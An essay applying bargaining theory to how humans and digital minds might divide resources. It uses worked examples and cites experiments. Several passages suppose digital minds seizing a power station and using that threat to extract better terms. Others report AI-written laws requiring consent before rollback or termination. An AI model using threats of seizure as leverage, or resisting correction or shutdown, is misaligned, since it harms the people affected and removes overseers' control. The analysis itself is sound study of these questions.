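# Disagreement points and bargaining power in negotiations between humans and digital minds

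## What humans and digital minds would bargain over

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how parties who can gain by cooperating divide the gain. Its central idea is that the division depends on what each party would have if they failed to agree. For example, a worker with a second job offer is better able to hold out for higher pay than a worker without one. Economists have long applied the theory to wages, trade and the sharing of profits. More recently, philosophers and AI researchers have applied it to dealings between humans and digital minds.

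A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has interests or acts as if it had goals. It could be an AI system or a brain emulation, which is a program that reproduces the workings of a brain closely enough to think as that brain would.

### Goals without a claim about consciousness

A bargainer needs goals, since without them no outcome would be better for it than any other, but it does not need to be conscious. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humanity and AI as two bargaining populations and takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance towards both, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. People do this with a chess program when they expect it to protect its queen. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*,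 hold that a digital mind could have preferences in this sense whether or not machines can be conscious. The preference could be as slight as wanting someone to press a certain red button at least once. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI at the safety organization Redwood Research, argues in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI only has to act as though it can make deals. The law already treats corporations in roughly this way, letting them own property and sign contracts although they feel nothing.

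Leaving consciousness out is convenient because nobody knows how to settle whether a digital mind is conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that combines theories of consciousness with evidence about a given system. For current language models it gave probabilities from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions used, and they warn against reading that range as an estimate. Consciousness affects whether anyone owes a digital mind good terms, but it matters much less to what terms the digital mind can extract.

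Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, a narrower class than digital minds in the sense used here. The experts' median estimates were 90% that such systems are possible in principle, 73% that someone will eventually create one, and 50% that this will happen by 2050. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably favours people who find the idea plausible. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put similar questions to 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The researchers' median estimates were 1% that such systems already existed, 25% that they would exist by 2034, and 70% that they would exist by 2100.

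### How digital minds differ from human bargainers

Anyone with the files and enough hardware can copy a digital mind exactly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that copying could allow digital minds to achieve in a fraction of a human lifetime population growth that would take humans centuries. Copying also weakens each digital mind's bargaining position, because an operator who deletes one can immediately start a copy of the newest version, whereas a human expert who quits takes her skills with her.

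An operator can also save a digital mind's state, shut the mind down and restart it later. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest preserving the saved states of early AI systems so that people could compensate them once strict safety measures are no longer needed. A human who accepted restrictions in exchange for later compensation might die before receiving it.

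A digital mind's speed is also adjustable. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, given enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities will think at least thousands of times faster than people. At a thousandfold speed, a one-week break in negotiations would feel like about nineteen years to the digital side. Running faster takes more hardware, so a digital mind might also bargain for speed.

People who control the hardware can examine what runs on it. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital mind that would inspect a private computer with full access, report whether a crime was going on there, and then discard its memories of everything else. When humans negotiate with each other, neither side can inspect the other's mind this way or has to fear that the other will.

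The owner of that hardware may also be the other party to the bargain. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an owner could imprison a digital mind, copy it against its will or manipulate it without anyone outside noticing. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that human control makes it hard for AI systems to know what is true. An AI may have no good way to tell whether an offer is real or part of a test.

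These features make it hard to say who is bargaining. A party is a mind or group of minds that bargains separately and must agree to the result. We can usually count humans by their bodies. For a chatbot, the candidates include a single conversation, a program running on one machine and the whole underlying model with all its copies. Transformer notes that an agreement with one conversation might not bind any other. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) points out that if someone rolls an agent back to an earlier state, splits it in two or rewrites it, the agreement would bind a different entity from the one that agreed. Mohseni mostly sets these difficulties aside by treating all humans as one party and all AI systems as another. Where an AI is only a tool with no goals of its own, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the second party.

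### What there is to divide

Humans need energy and land for food, heat and housing, and digital minds would need them for data centres and the power stations that supply them. The same resources may support very different amounts of life on each side. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of digital life in total.

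Compute, meaning processors and the time to run programs on them, is worth money to humans, and it determines how many digital minds can exist and how fast they think. Some of the conflict over energy and land therefore comes from demand for compute. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who expects well-paid human work to survive as long as the supply of AI is limited. But Smith grants that if people or machines can turn energy into computing, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable.

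Income would be hard to share between humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom describe a government that taxes the economy to pay everyone a basic income after AI has taken most jobs. If digital minds qualify and copy themselves quickly, the money soon runs out unless the equal payment falls below what a human needs to survive, towards the much smaller sum a digital mind needs. Paying each recipient according to how much they benefit would send the money to the digital minds, because the same amount buys one of them a year of life but buys a human only a day.

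A say in the rules may matter more than any particular resource, since tax and property rules determine who holds the resources. If each mind had one vote, a large enough population of copies would control those rules. Digital minds might also bargain over how others treat them. *Can AI agents make law?* analyses legal texts that AI agents wrote after debating among themselves. In 35 of 40 sessions, the agents included rules about consent, and some clauses required an agent's consent before anyone could roll it back, merge it with another, rewrite its values or terminate it. These clauses show what language models write when asked for laws, which is weak evidence of what any digital mind would insist on.

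### Feasible set, disagreement point and surplus

Suppose a town owns a power station and runs it badly, getting 4 units of electricity a day. A group of digital minds nearby gets 2 units a day from its own solar panels. If the digital minds manage the station and the townspeople maintain it, the two groups have 12 units a day between them. For simplicity, suppose each unit is worth one point to whoever receives it. These points are the payoffs, which measure how well an outcome serves a party's goals.

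The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing. Here it includes every pair of amounts that adds up to 12 or less. The town could have 7 and the digital minds 5, or the town could have all 12, but they could not have 7 each.

If the town and the digital minds reach no agreement, the town gets a payoff of 4 and the digital minds get 2. These payoffs are the disagreement point, or fallback, and neither group has a reason to accept less than its own fallback.

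The surplus is the parties' combined gain from reaching an agreement, compared with what they would have at the disagreement point. Here it is 12 − (4 + 2) = 6. If the two groups share the surplus equally, each gets 3 on top of its fallback, so the town ends up with 7 and the digital minds with 5. Equal sharing is only one possible rule, and bargaining theorists have proposed several.

Humans' and digital minds' gains in electricity are easy to compare because they are measured in the same unit, but satisfaction has no such unit. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, standard utility theory defines the strength of an agent's preference only relative to that agent's other preferences, so comparing a human's gain in satisfaction with a digital mind's requires a further assumption.

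### Why agreement can pay both sides

Once the two groups in the power-station example are producing all 12 units, one can gain a unit only if the other loses one. The conflict is much milder if one side needs only a little to do well. Shulman and Bostrom show this with three policies for a future in which some digital minds are "super-beneficiaries", their term for beings that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. They judge each policy by an ordinary human standard and by the standard of a total utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of everyone's well-being. The table adds rough zeros for the outcomes in which one side gets nothing.

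| Policy | Value by an ordinary human standard | Value by a total utilitarian standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of resources to humans | 100% | near 0% |
| 100% to digital minds | near 0% | 100% |
| 99.99% to digital minds, 0.01% to humans | 90% or more | about 99.99% |

The last column would also describe the digital minds' own view if each extra unit of resources were worth as much to them as the one before. Humans should then prefer to fight for everything only if their chance of total victory is above 90%, and the digital minds only if theirs is above 99.99%. These thresholds take the human value of the compromise as exactly 90% and leave out the damage a fight would do. Both sides therefore do better with the compromise whenever the digital minds' chance of winning is between 10% and 99.99%. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend the compromise as a hedge against moral error, although they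 think keeping it stable will be harder than describing it.

The 90% figure depends on enormous growth, which Shulman and Bostrom assume. A formula from Mohseni's model can be used to estimate how much growth is needed. Mohseni sets the human payoff at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands, with s = 1 for the world before AI. Each addition to x or s helps less than the last, and the payoff never exceeds 1. Humans with all the resources and no AI get about 0.63. With a share of 0.01%, they get back to 0.63 only when productivity has risen 10,000-fold, and they reach 0.9 at about 23,000-fold. If productivity rose only 1,000-fold, the same share would leave them at about 0.1, far worse off than before AI. But a share of 1% would then lift them above 0.99 and leave the digital minds with 99% of the resources. The case for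 compromise therefore still holds under slower growth, as long as the human share is larger.

### Explicit, implicit and hypothetical bargains

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have already tried a small bargain with an AI system. According to Transformer, they let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of misleading the experimenters, and in one version they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to object directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, so the result gives little reason to think that the model valued the money. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* argues that offers which AI systems could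 trust might allow trade instead of conflict that leaves everyone worse off.

Other bargains would happen without any talks. Mohseni's model requires only that the two populations can have different preferences, that each can affect how the other fares, and that the division depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating, which need not be war. For example, a government that rations electricity to data centres is bargaining implicitly if the digital minds inside respond by working more or less.

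An imagined bargain can also be used to judge a policy. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to list everyone with a stake in a situation, simulate a negotiation among them and treat the outcome as the moral answer. Bostrom and Shulman mention contractarian views, which derive moral rules from an agreement the parties would make. On these views, AI systems that could greatly help or harm people might deserve more weight. Shulman and Bostrom worry that this kind of weighting comes close to "might makes right".

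Even a hypothetical bargain needs a fallback, and the choice of fallback can reverse the result. Suppose the digital minds in the earlier example become able to seize the power station and run it alone. Without an agreement, they would then have 6 units and the town would have none. The surplus is still 6, but splitting it equally now gives the town 3 units and the digital minds 9. The townspeople do better by accepting than by refusing, but they end up with less than the 4 units they had before the digital minds arrived. Anyone who sets or judges such a bargain has to decide which fallback to use, and whether the power to seize the station should be allowed to affect the result.

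## Computing a division: Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and bargaining weights

An equal split like the one at the power station is harder to define when one side gains less and less from each extra unit, or when the two sides' payoffs have no common measure. Bargaining theorists have proposed rules for these cases, all of which determine a single agreement from the feasible set and the disagreement point.

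Suppose humans and a digital side divide one unit of resources, and x is the share that goes to humans. The human payoff is √x, so returns diminish, and a quarter of the resources gives humans half of their maximum payoff. The digital side's payoff is 1 − x, so its returns are constant. To begin with, both fallback payoffs are zero.

### Nash's axioms and formula

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out conditions that a solution should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Economists now call these conditions axioms and usually count four. Efficiency means the parties never settle on one agreement when another would make both better off. Symmetry means parties in interchangeable positions get equal payoffs. Scale invariance means the agreement stays the same if a party's payoff is measured in different units. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means the parties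 still choose the same agreement if other options are removed.

Nash did not list scale invariance separately, because it follows from how he defined payoffs, which have no natural unit. He defended independence by arguing that two rational parties who have found a fair bargain among many options should be willing to rule out some of the options they did not choose.

The only rule that fits all four axioms is to maximize the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks:

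(human payoff − human fallback) × (digital payoff − digital fallback)

In the example, this product is √x × (1 − x). It is about 0.354 when humans get half of the resources and 0.375 when they get a quarter. Setting its derivative to zero gives 1 − x = 2x, so the maximum is at x = 1/3, where the product is about 0.385. Humans get a third of the resources and a payoff of 0.577, and the digital side gets two thirds and a payoff of 0.667.

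Nash's proof changes the units so that both of these payoffs equal 1, which scale invariance allows. In the new units, the two payoffs add up to less than 2 at every other efficient division. At an equal split, for example, they are about 1.22 and 0.75. The feasible set therefore fits inside the larger, symmetrical set of all payoff pairs that add up to 2 or less. In the larger set, efficiency and symmetry require payoffs of 1 and 1. Since that agreement is also possible in the original set, independence requires it there too.

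Because the units are arbitrary, a Nash agreement can look lopsided without favouring anyone. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions such as a book, a bat and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, but the theory provides no way to compare Bill's points with Jack's. If they could also pay each other in money, and each extra bit of money were worth the same to them as the last, the rule would give them equal profits. The equal split at the power station follows the same reasoning.

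Nash assumed that the parties were equally skilled at bargaining, that they knew each other's preferences, and that neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The last assumption fails for digital minds that could seize a power station. In 1953 Nash extended the theory to parties who choose their fallbacks to put pressure on each other.

### Why diminishing returns lower the human share

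If humans also valued every unit equally, the Nash solution would give each side half. Humans get only a third because the solution maximizes the product of the two payoffs, and a small transfer raises that product when it increases one payoff by a larger percentage than it reduces the other. Starting from an equal split, moving one hundredth of the resources to the digital side raises its payoff by 2% but lowers the human payoff by only about 1%. Further transfers keep raising the product until the two percentages match, which happens when humans have a third.

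The parties' willingness to take risks leads to the same result. Suppose they are about to split the resources equally, and one side considers demanding 60% at the risk of collapsing the talks. For humans, success would raise the payoff from 0.707 to 0.775, so the demand is worth making only if the chance of collapse is below about 9%. The digital side's payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, so it would accept a chance of up to 17%. Humans therefore have more reason to settle, and the digital side can use this to push for more. Once the human share has fallen to a third, each side would accept up to about a 1.5% chance of collapse to gain another hundredth of the resources.

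This disadvantage depends on the agreement's outcome being certain. If the outcome is uncertain, a more cautious party can sometimes get better terms than a bolder one would.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Independence is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Suppose a law caps the human share at one half. The Nash solution stays at a third, since a third is still possible. But the cap has removed the outcomes humans would have liked best, so the digital side could argue that it is now making the larger sacrifice. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced independence with a different axiom, monotonicity. It requires that if new options raise the most one party could get at every payoff the other might demand, the first party does not end up worse off.

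The Nash solution can violate this requirement. Suppose humans and the digital side can each get a payoff of 1 if the other gets nothing, or both can get 0.75 by compromising. They can also choose among these options by lottery. The Nash solution is the compromise. A new technology then adds an option that gives the digital side 1 and humans 0.7. With lotteries, the most humans can get is now higher than before for any given positive payoff to the digital side. Yet the Nash solution moves to the new option, and the human payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

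The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement that gives both sides the same fraction of the largest gain each could get. In the running example, each side's largest possible gain is 1, which it would get by taking everything. The solution therefore requires √x = 1 − x, so x is about 0.382 and both payoffs are about 0.618. After the new technology arrives, the solution gives both sides about 0.77, so humans gain slightly.

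*Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* describes a strict choice between the two. Among rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, only Nash's also satisfies independence, and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's also satisfies monotonicity. Under the Nash solution, progress that widens human options could therefore leave humans worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires working out the best outcome each side could have had, even though neither will get it, and this gives the parties a reason to argue about those extremes. For example, setting the legal cap at one half cuts the human share under this solution from 0.382 to 0.268, although humans were never going to reach the cap.

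Humans sometimes do worse under Kalai–Smorodinsky than under Nash. Mohseni's payoff formula, 1 − e^(−sx), flattens much faster than a square root when productivity s is high. If productivity is 1,000 times its level before AI and the digital side's payoff is still 1 − x, the Nash solution gives humans about 0.7% of the resources and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives them about 0.5%. Either share gives them more than 99% of their maximum payoff.

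### Equal gains and the problem of units

The egalitarian rule, which Ehud Kalai characterized in 1977, gives both sides the largest possible equal gains over their fallbacks. It satisfies independence and monotonicity but not scale invariance. In the running example it gives humans a share of 0.382, the same as Kalai–Smorodinsky, because both sides have zero fallbacks and a maximum payoff of 1. Counting every human payoff double, however, changes the rule's condition to 2√x = 1 − x and lowers the human share to 0.172, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky shares stay the same.

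The egalitarian rule therefore requires deciding how much a human gain is worth compared with a digital one. This matters a great deal for what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries. Suppose resources do the digital side 100 times as much good as in the original example, so that its payoff is 100 × (1 − x). The egalitarian rule then gives humans 99% of the resources, because the digital side needs only 1% to gain as much as humans do. A utilitarian who maximized the sum of the payoffs would leave humans with 0.0025%, while the Nash solution would still give them a third.

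Rachmilevitch (2023) notes that the Nash agreement always lies between the utilitarian agreement and the egalitarian one. In the original units, the utilitarian agreement gives humans 0.25 and the egalitarian one gives them 0.382. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are useful when nobody can compare human and digital well-being, but they leave out the comparison even when someone can make it. A designer who is confident that one side suffers far more from going without has to include that judgement some other way.

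### Fallbacks, weights and the number of parties

Power, which does not appear in the axioms, enters the calculation through the fallbacks, the weight on each side's gain, and the number of parties.

Suppose the digital side can now get a payoff of 0.5 without an agreement, while humans would still get nothing. The Nash product becomes √x × (0.5 − x), which is largest when 0.5 − x = 2x, so the human share falls to 1/6. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the most humans could get is half of the resources, a payoff of 0.707, and the digital side's largest possible gain is 0.5. Setting √x / 0.707 equal to (0.5 − x) / 0.5 gives a human share of about 0.191. Under both rules, the digital side in effect takes half of the resources first, and the parties divide the rest in the same proportions as before.

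A better fallback helps humans in the same way. If they could secure a quarter of the resources without an agreement and the digital side could secure nothing, the Nash solution would give humans about 59%.

The table shows the human share under each rule. Fallbacks are zero except in the second column of results.

| Rule | Original example | Digital fallback of 0.5 | Human share capped at 0.5 | Human payoffs counted double |
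|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.382 | 0.191 | 0.268 | 0.382 |
| Egalitarian | 0.382 | 0.134 | 0.382 | 0.172 |

A bargaining weight stands for advantages that the fallback leaves out, such as patience or skill. The weighted Nash solution drops the symmetry axiom and maximizes

(human gain)^w × (digital gain)^(1 − w)

where w is a number between 0 and 1. With zero fallbacks, the human share in the example is w / (2 − w). Equal weights of 1/2 give the familiar third. Humans need a weight of 2/3, twice the digital side's, to get half of the resources. Gerchak (2016), in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, warns that researchers have started using such weights in applied work without understanding their implications well.

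A weight and a fallback can produce the same division at first but different divisions once the total changes. With zero fallbacks, a human weight of 2/7 gives humans 1/6 of the resources, the same share they got when the digital side's fallback was 0.5. Suppose the total then doubles to 2 units and the fallbacks stay the same. If the digital side's advantage came from its fallback, the human share rises to a quarter, because the fallback is now a smaller part of the total. If the advantage came from the weight, humans still get a sixth. A fallback also guarantees a party a minimum whatever the weights are, and a party with a weight near zero gets almost nothing beyond it. Someone who raises the digital side's fallback because it controls a data centre should not raise its weight for the same reason, since that would count the data centre twice.

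The number of parties matters even if nobody's strength changes. Suppose the digital side splits into two parties that must both agree, each valuing resources as the single side did. The Nash product then has three factors instead of two, and the human share falls from a third to a fifth. Humans would get the same fifth in a two-party bargain if the digital side had twice the humans' bargaining weight. In 1977 Kalai proved a general version of this link between adding parties and adding weight, which matters for minds that can copy themselves.

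### Patience and minds that run faster

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model offers one explanation of where bargaining weights come from. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide one unit, with no limit on the number of rounds. If a party rejects a proposal, it makes the next one a round later. Waiting makes the unit worth less to both. Suppose that neither party has diminishing returns, and that a one-round delay leaves the unit worth 90% as much to party A and 80% as much to party B.

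Let a be the share A keeps when A proposes, and b the share B keeps when B proposes. A has to offer B just enough that B gains nothing by waiting to make the next proposal, so 1 − a = 0.8b. By the same reasoning, 1 − b = 0.9a. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.714 and b = 0.357. A gets about 71% if A proposes first and about 64% if B does. The parties agree immediately because each can work out what would follow a refusal.

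The advantage of proposing first disappears as the time between offers shrinks. If A discounts the future at rate r_A and B at rate r_B, A's share approaches r_B / (r_A + r_B), which is about 68% here. This is also A's weight in the matching weighted Nash solution. A party's weight therefore increases with the other party's impatience.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares bargaining under impatience with bargaining under a risk that the talks will break down. Both lead to a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, but the payoffs and the disagreement point have to match the source of that pressure.

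How much a delay hurts a fast digital mind depends on how it discounts time. Suppose humans discount at 5% a year and the digital side thinks 1,000 times faster. If the digital side discounts at 5% for each year it experiences, its discount rate per calendar year is 1,000 times the human rate. Humans then have a bargaining weight of 1,000/1,001 and get about 99.8% of the resources in the running example. If the digital side instead discounts at 5% per calendar year, as it might if its goal were to build as many factories as possible by 2050, the weights are equal and humans get a third. If it discounts at only 0.05% per calendar year, humans get about 0.5%.

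Speed alone therefore does not weaken a digital mind's position. Experiencing a long wait weakens it only if the mind dislikes waiting, and a digital mind that could pause itself between offers would not experience the wait at all. Delay would still harm it if the resources lost value in the meantime. Speed also makes no difference if the parties settle because they fear a breakdown. For example, a 1% monthly chance that a government bans the deal is the same risk for a fast mind and a slow one.

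The model does not require parties to discount at a constant rate. *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (2018) proves that present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to the present, guarantees a single outcome without wasteful delay. Some other attitudes to time allow several outcomes, including some in which the parties hold out while the offers gradually rise. A digital mind's designers might give it such attitudes, so a prediction of quick agreement based on human impatience could be wrong.

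### How people respond to fallbacks in experiments

When two people divide a sum of money and value each pound equally, the standard solutions all predict that raising one person's fallback by £1 will increase that person's share by 50p and reduce the other's by 50p.

People respond to changes in their fallbacks much less than theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people bargain over a known sum with changing opponents, and set each person's fallback at random between 5% and 45% of the sum. In one game, both people named a demand at the same time and got only their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than the sum. In the other, they exchanged proposals until someone accepted or time ran out. People responded to fallbacks about 40% as much as predicted with simultaneous demands and about 60% as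 much with proposals. Anbarci and Feltovich show that ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the shortfall, but that a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can.

People might have ignored fallbacks that they saw as arbitrary. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports a later experiment in which 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen had to earn their fallbacks. They used a key to convert strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15p to their fallback for a bargain over £10. Some people had an easier task because their strings were shorter. In about a quarter of pairs, one person earned a fallback above £5 and so would have lost money by agreeing to an equal split. The table gives the response to fallbacks as a percentage of the predicted response.

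| Game | Both fallbacks below £5 | One fallback above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands | 27% | 70% |
| Exchange of proposals | 67% | 82% |

The attraction of an equal split explains much of this pattern. Equal splits made up 54% of agreements in the game of simultaneous demands and 42% in the game with proposals when neither fallback was above £5, but only 5% and 8% when one was. People seem to take moderate differences in power into account only when an equal split would leave someone worse off than refusing.

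If both sides at the power station responded half as much as predicted, the digital minds' new ability to seize it would cut the town's share from 6.5 units to 4.5, instead of from 7 to 3. But student bargainers share a habit of splitting things equally, which a digital mind may lack. A digital side that pressed its full advantage against people who expected an equal split could fail to reach an agreement.

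Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested the axioms by giving 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo virtual chicken farms. In each round, two people had five minutes to divide 150 hens by exchanging messages and proposals, and they earned real money from the eggs. The 12 versions of the problem differed in how many eggs each farm's hens laid, how heavily each farm was taxed, and how many hens each person would get without an agreement. A simulator showed both people's earnings under any division.

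The agreements supported efficiency, symmetry, independence and monotonicity, but not scale invariance. Bargainers who could see each other's earnings tried to make them equal, which means they were comparing payoffs across people. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both rule out such comparisons, and they predicted the agreements poorly. The most common agreement gave both people the same earnings. Some people accepted it even when it paid them as much as 44% less than their fallback, but they rarely did so when they would have lost 62% or more.

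On average, the agreements were closest to a rule that economists call deal-me-out. It gives both parties equal payoffs unless one would do better by refusing, and then it departs from equality only enough to match that party's fallback. In the running example, deal-me-out gives humans a share of 0.382. That share stays the same when the digital side's fallback rises to 0.5, because the digital side still does better with the equal payoff of 0.618 than by refusing. Under the Nash solution, the same rise halves the human share.

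These results show that the Nash solution poorly predicts what people will agree to when they can see and compare payoffs. In a bargain with digital minds, people might equalize whatever they can measure, such as electricity or money, even if the two sides benefit from it very differently. The results do not refute the Nash solution as advice about what a rational party could get, or as a standard for what it should get.

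The evidence on patience is weaker. Anbarci and Feltovich report that Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the cost of delay, along with four other features of alternating offers, and found responses between 48% and 88% of the predicted size. Heggedal and McKay (2024) found that changing the cost of delay had only small and mixed effects. A weight calculated from discount rates may therefore overstate how much an impatient person will concede.

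### People bargaining with language models

For *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) ran a version of Rubinstein's game at the University of Osaka in March 2026. Each of the 78 participants played ten rounds against either other people or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, bargaining over how to divide 100 points. One player made an offer, the other could reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first player could then reject that and make a final offer. After a delay of one stage, points were worth 60% as much to the first player and 40% as much to the second.

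If both players cared only about their own points, the first player would need to offer just 16. The first player could claim all 100 points in the final stage, which would be worth 60 points to that player one stage earlier. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 in the middle stage and could keep 40, which would be worth 16 to the second player at the start.

Almost nobody made such a low offer. Human first players offered an average of 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to GPT-5.4, and they proposed an equal split 27 times out of 130 to humans but 9 times to the model. GPT-5.4 rarely went that low either, offering exactly 40 points in 128 of its 130 opening offers in the same condition.

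People accepted unequal offers, those below 50 points, about as often from GPT-5.4 (86.0%) as from humans (85.3%). In another version, participants knew that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so the points they left to their AI opponent could become another participant's pay. Acceptance of unequal offers rose to 97.6%, although average opening offers to the model barely changed. People might therefore accept worse terms from a digital party if they believed that other humans would share in its gains.

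GPT-5.4's rejections were also hard to reconcile with trying to maximize its own points. After turning down a human's opening offer, it offered the human 58 or 59 points on average. In 40 of 41 such cases, its counteroffer would have left it with less, after the points lost to delay, than the offer it had just refused. But the model had nothing to gain from the points, and its instructions described the rules without giving it a larger goal. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a digital mind would bargain over something it wanted.

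Other experiments that Fu and colleagues review found more mixed results on how people treat AI opponents. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many people would give up money to face a human instead of an autonomous AI. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to reject unfavourable offers from an AI than similar offers from a human, but less likely to reject favourable ones. When Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers negotiate with language models acting as suppliers, the outcomes mostly resembled those between humans. But the models won higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange formal offers.

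## Choosing the outcome that applies if talks fail

People can reasonably disagree about which fallback a bargain should start from. Suppose that in the running example each side could use a different quarter of the resources on its own, and the remaining half is useful only if the two sides work together. The digital side is also strong enough to seize the humans' quarter. The Nash solution gives humans 48% of the resources if the calculation starts from what each side can use alone, but 17% if it starts from what each side would have after a seizure.

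### What would really happen

One candidate is a forecast of what would happen if the talks failed. Anyone trying to predict a bargain needs such a forecast, which requires knowing what each side would do after a failure, what they would lose, and what courts and governments would allow. This candidate favours whichever side would cope better with a breakdown, such as a company that can switch its model off or a digital side that can seize a power station.

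Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, distinguishes two kinds of breakdown: an impasse, in which the parties have not yet agreed but still could, and an exit, in which one of them leaves for good. In a strike, the impasse payoffs are what the workers and the firm get while the strike lasts, and the exit payoffs are what they would get if the workers took other jobs. When equally patient parties can exchange offers quickly, the impasse payoffs are the disagreement point. The exit payoffs only set a minimum for each party, because a threat to leave is not believable if the party would get less by leaving than by staying. Labour economists traditionally used the exit payoffs as the disagreement point, which Binmore argues is usually a mistake.

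While the two sides talk, the town makes 4 units a day at the power station and the digital minds make 2. Splitting the surplus above those amounts equally gives the town 7 and the digital minds 5. But the digital minds could get 6 by seizing the station, so they will refuse 5. The town has to offer them 6 and keeps 6, which is twice what it got when seizure was the disagreement point. If seizing the station would bring the digital minds only 4.5 units, the threat would not affect the agreement.

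This argument assumes that a seizure would end the talks. If the digital minds could take the station and then go on negotiating about who should maintain it, an impasse would give them 6 units and the town none. The town's share would fall back to 3.

### What a conflict would settle into

James Buchanan (1975), in *Constitutional Contract*, starts from a world without laws or property. Two people who lived on separate islands now share one. Each could gain by raiding the other's stores of bananas, so both put more effort into attack and defence until neither can do better by changing course alone. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution", a term he takes from Winston Bush. The two have a settled position from which to make contracts only once they reach it. Their first contract is to disarm, which frees both of them to produce more.

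The natural distribution can be very unequal. A much stronger party might eliminate the weaker one, or let it work and then take nearly everything it produces. Buchanan writes that in the second case, the disarmament agreement may resemble a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive.

In the running example, suppose humans can partly resist a seizure. The struggle settles with the digital side holding 40% of the resources and humans holding 4%, while another 6% is spent on weapons and guards. The Nash solution then gives humans 27%, compared with 17% if they could not resist at all.

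Working out a natural distribution requires estimating how good each side is at producing, attacking and defending, and how willing it is to attack. Nobody has observed a conflict between humans and digital minds, so these estimates would be largely guesswork. The method also penalizes restraint. Buchanan notes that a party may prefer anarchy to living off its own work if it has no moral objection to raiding and the other party does. A digital side trained never to harm humans would therefore start from a worse position than an equally capable one without that training. Buchanan was trying to explain how property rights could arise among unequal people, so anyone who uses the natural distribution as a standard of fairness needs a separate argument for it.

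### Life without the other side

The no-interaction baseline gives each party what it would have if the other did not exist or had never met it. Applying it requires knowing how well each side could manage alone. Humans may have forgotten how to run an electricity grid without AI, and digital minds may be unable to repair their own hardware. The baseline favours the more self-sufficient side, even if that side would be weak in a fight.

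Humans' position before AI is easier to measure, because governments kept records of incomes, health and life expectancy. Someone still has to choose a year and decide whether to add the growth that humans would have achieved without AI. The digital side did not exist then, so it starts with nothing. If humans start with a quarter of the resources, they again get about 59% under the Nash solution.

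This baseline is useful for checking whether AI has made people worse off, but it is less convincing as a fallback because the old world would not return if talks failed. Humans who had closed their old power stations and retrained their engineers could no longer rely on either. In Mohseni's model, the baseline and the fallback are separate, so humans can do better with an agreement than without one and still end up below their baseline.

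### Removing gains made at the other side's expense

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects both Buchanan's starting point and John Harsanyi's, which is based on threats. Gauthier argues that bargaining should start from a position in which nobody has gained by making someone else worse off. He takes this condition, which he calls the proviso, from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people who take unowned land must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

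Under the test in *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth, 1988), a party violates the proviso if the other party would have been better off without it and it is better off than it would have been without the other party. A party is exempt if it can avoid a loss only by imposing one on someone else. Digital minds that seized the town's power station would meet both conditions for a violation. The seizure therefore doesn't count under the proviso, and the bargain starts from 4 units for the town and 2 for the digital minds.

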